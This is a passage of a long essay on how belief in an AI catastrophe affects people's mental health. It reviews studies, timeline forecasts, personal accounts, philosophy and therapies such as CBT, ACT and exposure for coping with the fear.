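Guingrich and Graziano, in *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, found some support for the temperament explanation. Americans who were less neurotic and less lonely tended to have more favourable views of AI. The researchers recruited 402 people online in June 2023, according to PsyPost's *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*. As in the German survey, the results concern views of AI as a whole, and the study measured personality and opinion at the same time.

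An experiment would be more informative about causes. Researchers could give half the participants an article on AI extinction and the other half an article on something else, and measure everyone's mood before and after. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, although several published experiments are similar.

The closest study is a master's dissertation from Oxford, which Johanna summarised in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a post on a forum for effective altruists. Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans either to a control group or to read a frightening, hopeful or mixed article about catastrophic risks from AI. Of those who read the frightening article, 9% rated the existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group.

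After reading, participants reported what they had felt while reading. The experiment did not measure their mood beforehand for comparison, or later to show whether the fear lasted until the next day. Adding these measures would not have required more participants, because with about 300 people in each group, the experiment was already large enough to detect a difference in mood of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

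Johanna's analysis suggested that the frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk mainly by making them afraid. If so, distress made their beliefs grimmer within a few minutes. But participants reported their fear and their beliefs in the same sitting, so those who found the article convincing may have become afraid as a result. Johanna also urges caution about the results, because the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

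*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the average estimate of the existential risk from AI among 89 attendees at a public event at Harvard rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it. The organisers also asked how confident people were in their estimates and whether the risk should be a global priority. They did not ask how people felt, so the results can't show whether attendees' mood fell as their estimates rose.

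In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read stories about harm from AI. All the stories increased concern, but those about an individual victim increased it more than those based on statistics. Participants found the stories about individuals more vivid, which seemed to explain the difference. This fits Carlsmith's experience of accepting an argument but feeling little emotion about it while he couldn't picture the danger.

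A single article or talk can make people think the risk is higher, and an alarming one can frighten them, at least briefly. No one knows whether it makes anyone sleep worse a month later.

### Purpose and company

An average effect close to zero could mean that the belief affects nobody, or that it harms some people and helps others.

Concern about a global danger sometimes goes with feeling better. Poikolainen and colleagues mention an argument from the 1980s that worry about nuclear war is related to positive aspects of mental health. In the Bristol study, people who were very concerned about climate change had slightly higher wellbeing than the unconcerned (47.1 versus 45.9 on a scale from 14 to 70). The difference disappeared after adjustment, so the concern itself may not have caused it.

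If concern does help, it is probably because it gives people something worthwhile to do and others to do it with. Major-Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which collective action on climate change seemed to protect people from some of the harm of climate anxiety, but they found no such benefit from individual actions, such as flying less or eating less meat. Among very concerned people, those who had taken 15 of these actions had a higher predicted depression score than those who had taken none (9.7 compared with 7.5), though the evidence that action made any difference was weak.

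The relief that some of Greenberg's respondents reported after starting work on global problems may therefore have come partly from having colleagues. Someone like Joan could give up meat for the climate or stop using chatbots out of fear of AI, and still be alone with her worry.

### Valentine's trauma hypothesis

In *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025), Valentine proposes a version of the idea that distress comes before the belief. The post appeared on LessWrong in mid-2025, a few months after a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years.

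The essay begins with Valentine's parents, who had heard many warnings about the end of the world. When they were young, people told them that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s and that a population collapse would destroy civilisation before 2000. Later warnings concerned the millennium bug and the Mayan calendar. Valentine's father thought that people who couldn't face their own deaths projected that fear onto the world, and so turned plausible concerns into existential ones.

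Valentine suggests an earlier cause. Many people who fear AI catastrophe may have suffered as infants, perhaps because nobody held them, before they had any concept of a mother, a person or time. On this account, they can't remember the pain as an event, so it affects how they see the whole world. An infant cries for comfort, but these adults can "cry" only by describing the world as horrifying. When others agree, they feel heard but not comforted, so they describe it as even worse.

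According to the essay, the mechanism is hard to notice because AI really is dangerous. If someone points out the emotional problem, people can reply that the danger is real, which is true but doesn't show that they perceive it accurately. A friend of Valentine's compared the way people talk about the threat to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever without getting any higher.

Valentine also criticises the community's main strategy of the past two decades or so, which has been to frighten people into giving money, doing research or frightening others. In Valentine's analogy, this makes sense if the house is burning, but if it is sinking slowly into quicksand, everyone ends up exhausted and the house still sinks. Valentine blames the strategy for burnout and some dishonest behaviour, and misses the hopeful vision the community had in 2011. The essay describes a retreat where Valentine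 was explaining humanity's neglected problems to a facilitator, who said Valentine seemed upset and offered a hug. Valentine burst into tears and felt better, although neither of them had learned anything about existential risk.

Valentine asked readers to reconsider their focus on doom in January 2028 if the situation still felt basically as it did in 2025. The proposal resembles a stop-loss order, which investors sometimes place to sell if the price falls to a level they chose in advance, so that they don't have to decide under pressure. Valentine supported the current efforts and didn't ask anyone to stop before then.

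Many readers replied that 2028 was the wrong date. One wrote that most people with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, and that the proposal made no sense under about 80% of registered predictions. Valentine answered that this was news, because almost everyone seemed to be worrying about the next few years. Another reader suggested 2032 or 2034, because growth in computing power would probably slow around 2030 if AI had not transformed the world by then.

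The arithmetic supports these readers. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will eventually cause a catastrophe and, if it does, a 20% chance that it will happen before 2028. If they reach 2028 without a catastrophe, their 50% should fall to about 44%. One reader also drew the opposite conclusion about effort, and recommended relaxing now and working harder as the danger approached.

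AI has advanced considerably since the essay. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and AI has since progressed from competition problems to research mathematics. By September 2026, Coxon was warning that his former employers were racing towards AI that improves itself. One reader who replied in 2025 had expected 2028 to look mostly the same, which now seems unlikely.

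It is harder to say whether Valentine's condition will apply. If the condition is that AI looks basically as it did in 2025, it isn't met, and nobody has to reconsider anything. Valentine also describes it as more evidence of "increasing direness than of actual manifest doom", which fits the end of 2026 well. But someone who correctly expected a catastrophe in 2032 would also see growing danger and no catastrophe in 2028.

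The trauma hypothesis is even harder to test. Valentine admits that it would be hard to disprove conclusively, and says that people confident in their view of AI can reasonably ignore it. Some readers found it more plausible than Valentine's earlier essay, "Here's the exit", but others objected that even if the predictions failed, trauma would be only one of many possible reasons. One said they were grimmer and more traumatised than most people on the forum, yet had much longer timelines.

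Another reader pointed out that parts of the hypothesis could be tested. Researchers could give people a standard mood questionnaire and see whether those who become convinced of the danger feel worse. They could also see whether people who take up meditation or exercise feel better, and whether they then become less likely to believe in the danger. If the hypothesis is right, comforting people should make at least some of them less pessimistic, even if they hear no new arguments about AI.

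The replies also include anecdotes that support other explanations. An author of *AI 2027* said it had been "really nice, psychologically" to have timelines getting longer again, which suggests that the belief had been affecting how they felt. Someone else said their periods of depression and burnout had little to do with timelines and more to do with where they were working. A third person knew a student who had absorbed the idea that everyone must work at full speed or die, took on far too much and had a breakdown. In that case, the belief seems to have caused harm by leading the student to overwork.

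### What follows if anxious people believe it?

Valentine says only that the danger from AI is probably less dire than it seems. Even if anxiety makes people believe in an AI catastrophe, it doesn't follow that there won't be one, as some made-up numbers show.

Imagine a man who gives the claim a 10% chance and can't judge the arguments himself. He learns that Joan has studied them and believes the claim. Suppose that 80% of people like Joan would believe it if it were true, and 20% would believe it if it were false. Her belief is then four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so he should multiply his odds by four. They go from 1:9 to 4:9, which is a probability of about 31%.

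He then learns that Joan is an anxious person. Suppose that anxious people accept frightening claims so readily that 60% of them would believe this one even if it were false. Her belief now supports the claim by a ratio of only 80 to 60, or about 1.33 to 1, so his estimate should be about 13%.

| People like Joan | Would believe it if true | Would believe it if false | Strength of the evidence | His 10% becomes |
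|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 80% | 20% | 4 to 1 | 31% |
| Anxious | 80% | 60% | 1.33 to 1 | 13% |
| Anxious, and also quicker to believe it if true | 95% | 60% | 1.58 to 1 | 15% |
| As likely to believe it either way | 80% | 80% | 1 to 1 | 10% |

So if he has been relying on Joan's judgement, her anxiety should matter a good deal to him. It removes most of the reason she gave him to raise his estimate, but it gives him no reason to go below the 10% he started with. Her belief would justify a lower estimate only if people like her were more likely to believe the claim if it were false than if it were true, and anxiety alone is unlikely to cause that.

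If he hears that a thousand people agree with Joan, he should ask how many of them reached the belief independently, because people who frightened one another into it may provide little more evidence than one person would.

The same reasoning applies to people who reject the claim. With the original numbers, 20% of people would reject it if it were true and 80% if it were false, so learning that a calm neighbour rejects it should lower his estimate from 10% to about 3%. But the neighbour may dislike frightening ideas so much that he would be 60% likely to reject this one even if it were true. In that case, the neighbour's disbelief should lower the estimate only to about 8%.

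The fears Valentine's parents remembered are a different kind of evidence. If many earlier predictions of disaster failed, that may be a reason to start with an estimate below 10%, whatever mood the people who made them were in. This evidence is weaker than it looks for extinction, because nobody would be alive to remember a prediction of human extinction that came true.

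## What does it do to people to expect the end within years?

Some people who expect the end within years become anxious or depressed, others say they enjoy life more, and others carry on much as before. Nobody has measured how common each response is, and most of the evidence comes from forum posts by people who felt strongly enough to write.

Short timelines make the risk personal. Joan could think AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone this century and still assume she will see her daughter grow up. If she thinks there is a 20% chance of it happening in the next ten years, that affects whether she should pay into her pension this month. Each new forecast can upset her again.

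### A deadline that moves

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, pushed its forecasts back during 2025 and then brought them sharply forward in 2026. Two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, have recorded the date by which they think AI has an even chance of outperforming top human experts at almost everything. The dates below come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, except for the final row, which comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

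| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (whole team) | 35–65% chance before 2028 (whole team) |

In January 2026, Kokotajlo's date was nearly five years away, but by November the same milestone might have been little more than a year away. The forecasts had started to shorten in the spring, when Kokotajlo moved his date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). But in August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

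November's change came mainly from an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4%, so someone who had read every update carefully would still have been shocked.

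Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had felt psychological relief when AGI timelines were lengthening. When they shortened again, he wrote on X that he felt afraid, sad and angry, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine had guessed that forecast dates would move slightly later while AGI stayed "just around the corner". That guess fits 2025 but not November 2026.

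The forecasts could easily change again. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how hard it assumed its test questions were. Other forecasters disagree with the new dates. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil sees about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

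People can also easily mistake a forecast for a date of death. The AI Futures Project complained that newspapers had wrongly implied it was confident about 2027, under headlines such as "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". A median forecast of 2028 means there is a 50% chance that the milestone comes later, and the milestone is a level of AI ability, which people may survive.

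### What people say it is like

One member of an effective altruism forum sought counselling when their AI timelines shortened by about 20 years over a few months. They compared it to a terminal diagnosis that had an uncertain date and that few people around them shared. Antidepressants helped. They kept saving for retirement, but also spent more freely, threw more parties and moved their career towards AI.

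A parent on the same forum wrote that reading *AI 2027* had left them in tears, mostly because their son might not reach adulthood. A friend of theirs had months of low mood after AI progressed faster than expected. Another compared the experience to crossing a very high glass bridge, where he feels normal until he looks down. A second parent, who lectures on global catastrophes and thinks about the danger every day, said it didn't bother him much and made him more grateful for time with his son, who had faced worse odds in intensive care as a newborn.

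The posts from November 2026 are just as varied. In *I won't be able to avert catastrophe*, nonplus (2026) describes feeling like a man in a boat pushing a huge tanker with a stick, and grieves for children who may never experience the world as it was. In *Elegy for What's Left of the Normal*, Jiao (2026), who is finishing university in Chicago, also mourns, but with little dread. Jiao writes, "I live more, because I expect this moment to end soon," and compares the feeling to the last months before moving abroad, when a person starts to notice a friend's jokes.

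Sarah, who writes a blog called Longer Ramblings, tries to carry on as normal. She can think about the end for minutes or hours before she goes back to assuming there is plenty of time. She calls this a form of denial and recommends it outside work. When a friend gets engaged, being happy for them means imagining decades of marriage, and she doesn't want to be silently counting down the time left. She also worries that people who believe time is short will pity everyone else, or make impulsive choices about money, sex and drink.

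Sarah quotes C. S. Lewis's essay on the atomic bomb in support of ordinary life. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, draws a different lesson from the same essay. He thinks people facing the bomb should lobby their governments for treaties, according to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026).

### Why aren't people in their seventies miserable?

If Joan's 20% risk covers the next ten years, it is equivalent to a constant risk of about 2.2% a year. In recent American life tables, men reach that yearly risk of dying at about 70 and women at 73 or 74.

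| Chance of catastrophe | Risk per year | Age with a similar risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| 20% over 50 years | 0.4% | early fifties |
| 20% over ten years | 2.2% | early seventies |
| 50% over ten years | 6.7% | early eighties |
| 20% over three years | 7.2% | early eighties |

Most people in their early seventies face a yearly risk of death of about 2.2%, and they generally aren't miserable. *A snapshot of the age distribution of psychological well-being in the United States* (2010), by Arthur Stone and colleagues, analysed a telephone survey of about 340,000 Americans. People in their seventies rated their lives more highly than people in their fifties did, and reported less stress and worry. The survey compared different generations at one time, so it can't show that people grow happier as they age, but its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that this level of danger usually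 makes people miserable.

The yearly figure also understates the risk for older people, because the ordinary risk of dying rises with age. A 71-year-old's chance of dying within ten years is closer to 30% than 20%.

Older people may cope well with having little time left partly because they have had decades to get used to the idea, and their friends are in the same position. The psychologist Laura Carstensen has argued that people who see their time as limited care more about close relationships and less about goals that pay off later. This shift doesn't seem to depend only on age. In a 1998 study, Carstensen and Barbara Fredrickson found that younger men with symptoms of HIV, which was then often fatal, resembled much older people in how much weight they gave to the emotional side of relationships.

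But Joan has more to lose. If she is 45, she could otherwise expect to live about 37 more years, so each year of facing a 2.2% risk reduces her life expectancy by around ten months. For a 71-year-old with about 15 years left, the reduction is about four months. Joan's ordinary yearly risk is around 0.2%, so the danger from AI multiplies it roughly tenfold, and her friends may think she is being ridiculous.

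An AI catastrophe would also kill Joan's daughter. A woman of 71 can usually expect her children to outlive her, and can take comfort in that. If everyone dies at once, nobody is left to grieve, but nothing Joan cares about continues either. The parent whose fear centred on their son found their husband's death slightly less sad to imagine if they imagined dying too, but this gave them no comfort when they thought about their son.

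### Knowing that one is dying

People with a terminal illness might be a closer comparison, because many of them learn suddenly that they have much less time than they thought. Research is mixed on whether knowing this makes them feel worse.

In *Coping and Prognostic Awareness in Patients With Advanced Cancer* (2017), Ryan Nipp and colleagues studied 350 people recently diagnosed with incurable lung or digestive cancer. Those who described themselves as terminally ill had a worse quality of life and more depression and anxiety than those who did not. Some ways of coping, such as looking for something positive in the situation, seemed to reduce this effect.

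Harvey Chochinov and colleagues studied 200 cancer patients near the end of life in *Prognostic awareness and the terminally ill* (2000). Depression was nearly three times as common among the minority who did not acknowledge their prognosis as among the rest.

Timing may explain some of the difference, since Nipp's patients had only recently been diagnosed, whereas many of Chochinov's had had longer to adjust. But neither study shows that awareness changed anyone's mood. Worse symptoms may both lower patients' mood and make them more likely to realise that they are dying, and depression may make this harder to acknowledge.

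Andrea Enzinger and colleagues (2015) asked 590 patients with advanced cancer whether a doctor had told them how long they might live. Those who remembered being told had more realistic expectations but were not more distressed. This result is encouraging for people who give bad news honestly, though doctors may have chosen to tell the patients who seemed able to cope.

These results probably apply best to the first months after someone's timelines shorten. Cancer brings pain and disability, which lower mood by themselves, while someone who fears AI may be physically healthy. One forum member had for years put the probability of an AI catastrophe above 50% and had noticed no harm to their mental health. They thought the belief was more like not believing in heaven than like having cancer. But a cancer patient's doctors and family usually agree about the illness, and the patient can hope that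 those people will live on.

### If nobody comes after us

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that this last difference matters more than it seems. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he uses "afterlife" to mean the lives of other people after one's death. He asks readers to imagine living out a normal lifespan, but knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. Although the disaster wouldn't shorten their lives, Scheffler thinks most people would be horrified and lose interest in much of what they do.

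Some activities would obviously lose their purpose. A researcher might see no point in working on a cancer treatment that would take 50 years to develop. Scheffler thinks the loss would extend to art, scholarship and perhaps some everyday pleasures, because people understand these as parts of a continuing human history.

The asteroid would also kill people's loved ones, which could account for the horror. Scheffler therefore gives a second example, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity becomes infertile but nobody dies early. He predicts that people would still despair. People already know that they will die and still find life worthwhile, so he concludes that in some ways the survival of strangers not yet born matters more to them than their own.

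In a reply in the same book, Harry Frankfurt argues that many things would keep their value. Music would still be beautiful, friends would still be good company, and a researcher might enjoy a scientific problem even if the answer never helped anyone.

Susan Wolf's reply, also in the book, starts from the fact that humanity will eventually die out anyway. In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, a boy stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The scene is funny because the end is so far away. Wolf asks why an end in 100 years should make homework worthless if an end in billions of years does not. People might despair at first and then find that they still had reason to care for one another.

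Mark Johnston made a related objection in his review *Is Life a Ponzi Scheme?* (2014). If each generation's life has value only because another follows it, the last generation's life has none, and by the same reasoning neither does the life of any earlier generation. Scheffler can answer that only some of the value depends on later people, and that he is mainly predicting how people would react.

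People who expect an AI catastrophe provide only weak evidence about that prediction, because few of them are certain that one will happen. Sarah's wish to imagine a friend's long marriage fits Scheffler's view, and Jiao's sharper enjoyment of the present fits Frankfurt's. Uncertainty should also limit Joan's loss. If half the value of her projects depends on people living after her, a 20% chance that nobody will reduces their expected value by 10%.

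Scheffler's argument may explain some of the distress about futures in which people survive. Jiao met an archaeologist who joked about a museum displaying her notebook in 100 years, and Jiao's first thought was that the profession would no longer exist. People could live on after her without continuing any of her work.

### Savings, teeth and children

Gioino reports that Soares has not paid into his American retirement account for about ten years and thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than a decade left. Another person wrote on LessWrong that short timelines had made them stop worrying about long-term health. They no longer cared much about the risk of dying from cars or Covid, and decided against an uncomfortable mouth guard that would have protected their teeth. They also planned a trip to Thailand that they had put off for years.

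Suppose Joan thinks there is a 30% chance that her savings will never matter, either because everyone will be dead or because AI will have made everyone rich. If she invests $1,000 at 3.5% a year above inflation, she will have about $2,000 after 20 years. With a 70% chance that she will need the money, its expected value is $1,400. That is 30% less than if she were certain to need it, but still more than the $1,000 she invested.

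She should probably save a little less, but not 30% less. Suppose she has $100,000 to divide between the present and her retirement, earns no interest, has no other income, and benefits equally from each doubling of what she spends in either period. If she were sure to need the money later, she should save half. With a 70% chance of needing it, she should divide it in the ratio 1 to 0.7, which means saving about $41,000. That is only 18% less, because poverty in old age would hurt her more than some extra spending now would help.

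Even with an 80% chance that the money would never matter, Joan should save about $17,000. A week after the November forecast, Annapurna (2026) asked LessWrong readers, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* One reader replied that someone who sees an 80% chance of being dead in two years still needs a plan for the other 20%. That reader was being more careful with money, to get through a strange period. Joan might well lose her job to AI before it does anything worse, which is a reason to save more.

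If Joan treats her 30% forecast as a certainty and stops saving $5,000 a year, she will have about $59,000 less after ten years. She will have enjoyed spending the money, but there is a 70% chance that she will need the savings. In that case, she will have harmed herself by overreacting to the forecast, even if her probability was reasonable. Soares has a better case for his choice, since he gives a much higher probability and may think the money does more good now.

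A 30% cut in expected benefits should change only decisions that were already fairly close. A plan is still worthwhile if, before the cut, its later benefits were more than about 1.4 times its present burdens. Giving up smoking would easily pass this test, though the mouth guard might not.

The arithmetic is less helpful for deciding whether to have children. If the risk stayed at 2.2% a year, a baby born now would have about a 67% chance of turning 18 without an AI catastrophe. For most of history, close to half of all children died before adulthood, and people still thought children worth having, though they had little reliable contraception. One forum essay reassures would-be parents by comparing AI with ordinary dangers such as opioid overdoses, which kill about 1.5% of Americans. The comparison works for its author, who puts the risk from AI at around 2%, but it would not reassure Joan.

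Estimates of the probability of catastrophe can't settle whether a short, happy life is good for a child, because that is a moral question. The frightened parent took comfort in how happy their son already was, and in a friend's remark that AI might raise his life expectancy, because he could live so much longer if things went well. People who are undecided about having children can't simply wait for better forecasts, because fertility declines with age.

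Short timelines can also make it seem pointless to look after one's mental health. In *Mental health on the (AI) periphery*, makataomu (2026) describes putting off for about six months writing about years of depressive feelings and suicidal thoughts, partly because so little time seemed to be left. makataomu still has short timelines but now thinks people can improve their lives fairly quickly, so the effort can be worthwhile even if those timelines are right.

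## Can people feel better without changing what they believe?

People can probably feel better, at least to some extent, without changing what they believe. Several kinds of therapy try to reduce distress without disputing whether the feared event will happen. They have helped people who face real dangers, such as former cancer patients who fear the disease will return. Nobody seems to have tested them in a controlled trial on people who fear an AI catastrophe.

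Some of these people are wary of feeling better. Rodriguez describes their worry that if the world is on fire, anyone who feels calm can't have taken in the situation. If that is right, a therapy that calmed Joan and helped her sleep would also leave her mistaken about the danger.

### Is calm a mistake?

An example in Yudkowsky's 2006 essay on the virtues of rationality seems to support this view, but it depends on a false belief. A hot iron approaches someone's face, and the person stays calm because they believe it is cool. That calm is a mistake. Someone who knew the iron was hot and calmly stepped aside would not be making the same mistake. The objection to Joan's calm therefore has to be that a feeling can be wrong even when the belief behind it is right.

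Philosophers call an emotion "fitting" if it represents its object correctly. Fear fits a charging bull but not a harmless beetle. In 2000, the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson distinguished whether an emotion is fitting from whether it is morally right to feel it. As Yao explains, they warned against concluding that an emotion is unfitting merely because it is wrong to feel it, since a cruel joke may be funny even if nobody ought to laugh at it.

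Whether a feeling is useful is also separate from whether it is fitting. Fritz, in *Fitting Anxiety and Prudent Anxiety*, imagines a billionaire who will pay you $1,000 if you aren't amused by a very funny joke. The money gives you a reason not to be amused, but it doesn't make the joke less funny. Similarly, Joan's need for sleep gives her a reason to want less fear, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe.

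An emotion can also be too weak or too strong for the situation. Fritz describes learning of a significant chance of a massive ecological disaster and feeling only the twinge one feels when a niece may be about to stub her toe. That reaction seems too weak, and feeling nothing would be no better. By this standard, calm is too weak a response to a 20% chance of human extinction, so the objection is partly right.

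However, the same standard would require almost everyone to be anxious almost all the time. On Fritz's account, anxiety fits any bad outcome that might or might not happen. If some anxiety is fitting when you have a one-in-1,000 chance of losing your most prized possessions and spending three months in solitary confinement, it is also fitting about cancer, war, car accidents and identity theft. Nobody could feel all this anxiety, and anyone who came close would be miserable. Joan was already less anxious than the standard requires long before she heard about AI.

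In a later paper, *Why Fittingness Is Only Sometimes Demand-Like*, Fritz argues that some fitting emotions are optional. A person who hears slightly worrying news about the stock market does nothing wrong by not worrying. But a wildfire near one's home seems to call for fear, and I suspect likely and imminent extinction would be more like the wildfire.

A person can recognise a danger and act on it without being afraid. Paytas (2021), in *Be Not Afraid*, defines fear as partly an urge to avoid a danger, and says this urge would persist, at least briefly, after the person had decided to face the danger. In one of his examples, a boxer thinks about faking an injury before a fight. Her challenger knows that she too will probably get hurt, but can't wait to start. Only the first boxer is afraid. Paytas considers this kind of fearlessness a higher virtue than courage, which requires a fear to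 overcome. According to a review of *Rational Sentimentalism*, D'Arms and Jacobson also accept that virtuous people won't fear everything fearsome.

Joan's calm might therefore be unfitting even if it rests on no false belief. Whether she should want a more fitting reaction depends largely on what fear would do for her. Fritz points out that anxiety makes people gather information and act cautiously, which helps if they can do something about the danger. Anxiety doesn't help someone who must wait five minutes to hear how a relative's surgery went. Joan is in between, because the outcome is still open but she has very little influence over it.

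The psychologist David Burns asks patients to imagine a dial that controls how much of an emotion they feel. He noticed that some patients resisted treatment because they thought the therapist wanted to turn their fear down to zero, which seemed wrong to them. When Greenberg asked Rodriguez about the dial in their 80,000 Hours interview, she said she would turn her fear down a lot, but not off. People can answer this way without first deciding how much fear is warranted.

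### Should feelings match the state of the world?

Soares thinks people should stop trying to make their mood match how bad they believe things are. He imagines everyone has a dial for how grim they feel, with seven to twelve settings. Many people turn it up when they hear about an earthquake, and feel guilty if they can't stay grim for long enough. But a dial with twelve settings can't represent billions of lives, and if it could, it might stay at the maximum until humanity was safe. Soares would have people set it according to the task at hand, grimmer when the work gets hard and lighter when they have a chance to rest.

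Even a few settings could cover extinction. If each setting stood for ten times as many deaths as the one below, eleven settings would cover everything from one death to ten billion. But Joan would then react to her mother's death at the lowest setting. Any scale that leaves room for extinction will make the rest of her life seem emotionally trivial, and that is a better reason to follow Soares than the small number of settings.

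Carlsmith's advice to worry now as much as one expects to worry later goes in the opposite direction. One of Yudkowsky's co-workers thinks both approaches help some people and either can go too far. That seems right, and I think Carlsmith's advice is most useful when someone has a decision to make. If Joan feels nothing while deciding whether to give money to a campaign for AI regulation, she may give too little weight to a danger she believes in, but that doesn't mean she should also feel dread at dinner.

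Calm may also make people less persuasive. One researcher argued on an effective altruism forum that the public expects anyone who believes in a terrible danger to be outraged, and will suspect that a calm person is insincere. This is a reason to show anger in a speech or at a protest, but a weaker reason to feel it in private.

### When the client has already considered the evidence

Cognitive restructuring is the part of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) that tests distressing thoughts. Greenberg gives the example of a client who is upset because a friend hasn't replied to a text. The therapist asks what thought is behind the feeling, and the client might say "my friend doesn't like me any more". The therapist and client then list the evidence for and against that thought, and the client often ends up with a more realistic one and feels better.

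Greenberg thinks it is unhelpful to ask someone who has already studied existential risk to consider the evidence. If a therapist asked Joan to consider the evidence that AI is dangerous, she could truthfully answer that she already had, and that this was why she had come. She may also have read far more about the subject than the therapist.

Jo recommends cognitive restructuring for AI anxiety, but the example is about employment. The patient replaces "AI will completely replace my job" with the thought that AI may automate some tasks, while human judgement and relationships will still matter. For many patients the new thought will be more accurate, but "AI may kill everyone" has no equally safe replacement.

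Restructuring could still help with Joan's other thoughts. She may believe that she has to hear about every new model immediately, that a good mother wouldn't enjoy a film at a time like this, or that she couldn't cope with another bad forecast. She can test these beliefs without settling anything about AI. Greenberg also says that anyone who is certain of doom is overconfident, so a therapist could reasonably question a client whose estimate of doom had gone from 20% to 100%.

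### Joan checks the news forty times a day

Suppose Joan now checks for AI news 40 times a day, spending two minutes each time, or 80 minutes in total. Each check calms her briefly, and then she wonders what she has missed. She still thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and none of the following methods requires her to change that estimate.

She could begin by accepting the feeling. When dread comes, she notices it, names it, and pays attention to where she feels it in her body. She doesn't argue with it or reach for her phone to make it go away. Then she goes back to what she was doing, whether or not the dread has gone. She accepts that she feels afraid and that a catastrophe is possible, without accepting that it should happen. Greenberg compares this to a patient who will probably die within a year but has some chance of survival. The patient can stop mentally rebelling against the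 possibility of death and still take every treatment that might help.

Acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) adds a technique called defusion, in which a person notes that they are having a thought. In Jo's example, "I will fail because of AI" becomes "I am currently having the thought 'I will fail because of AI'". Joan would say that she was having the thought that everyone will die. That statement is true whether or not everyone dies, so it gives her no reason to revise her estimate. It can give her a moment to decide whether to act on the thought. If she told herself that it was *only* a thought, she would be implicitly disputing it.

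Exposure means facing what one fears until it becomes easier to bear. Joan's fear doesn't ease, even though she might think she already does this forty times a day. Greenberg explains why, using the example of a friend who flies regularly and is still terrified. The friend constantly checks the weather and cancels his flight if it looks doubtful. He learns only that flying is safe for people who check the weather obsessively and fly on perfect days.

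In exposure and response prevention, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), the patient faces the trigger and then refrains from the ritual. Joan could read one alarming headline, let her anxiety rise, and wait 15 minutes before looking at anything else. When that became manageable, she could wait an hour, and later a morning. She would learn that she can stand not knowing the latest news and that her checking was never protecting her daughter, and she could learn both without coming to believe that AI is safe.

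This treatment works well for OCD itself. In a 2005 trial of 122 adults by Edna Foa and colleagues, 62% of those who received it improved substantially, compared with 8% of those who took a placebo. Joan may not have OCD, and people with the disorder often fear things that are very unlikely, so she shouldn't expect the same result.

Limiting the news removes some of the triggers. Greenberg subscribes to a service that sends him one story a day, and suggests that people who need to follow AI choose a few sources they trust. He says a reliable system lets them stop monitoring the rest of the time. Jo also advises patients not to search before bed or when their anxiety is high. One AI researcher had trouble sleeping while reading *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, at bedtime. He didn't make the connection until his girlfriend suggested it, and he slept well again after he stopped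 reading the book.

Greenberg guesses that at least 97% of the time, checking the news only reminds people of a danger they already knew about. If so, Joan learns something new from at most about one of her forty daily checks. If she looked once a day, she would learn it roughly 12 hours later on average. She is a bookkeeper, and it is hard to think of anything she would do differently if she heard the news 12 hours sooner.

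Turning off notifications completely might not be the best plan. Nicholas Fitz and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 237 smartphone users in India to different notification schedules. Those who received notifications in three batches a day felt less stressed and more in control. Those who received none gained little and were more anxious about missing something.

Joan will also need rest, and may feel that she doesn't deserve it. Even grief comes in waves, and a few days after a death, a bereaved person may eat breakfast without thinking about the death. Greenberg points out that Olympic athletes don't train at full effort every day, because they would get injured and lose. Joan can likewise plan evenings without AI. Scrolling through social media wouldn't count as rest. Greenberg suggests replacing it with something that meets the same need but that one is glad to have done, such as a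 walk or a call to a friend.

Useful action may slightly reduce the danger, and it gives people something worth doing. Greenberg connects the second effect with behavioural activation, a treatment for depression. Patients list activities they used to enjoy, predict how much they will enjoy each one now, do it, and then rate their actual enjoyment. They usually enjoy it more than they predicted. Joan could try this with choir practice, and also write to her member of Congress once a month.

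People risk choosing whatever action relieves their fear fastest. A campaigner who organises protests against AI development has seen frightened people lose patience with slow work and hope for a video that will change everyone's mind within days. The campaigner also describes an impulse to keep the danger in mind at all times, as if refusing to live normally were a way of fighting it.

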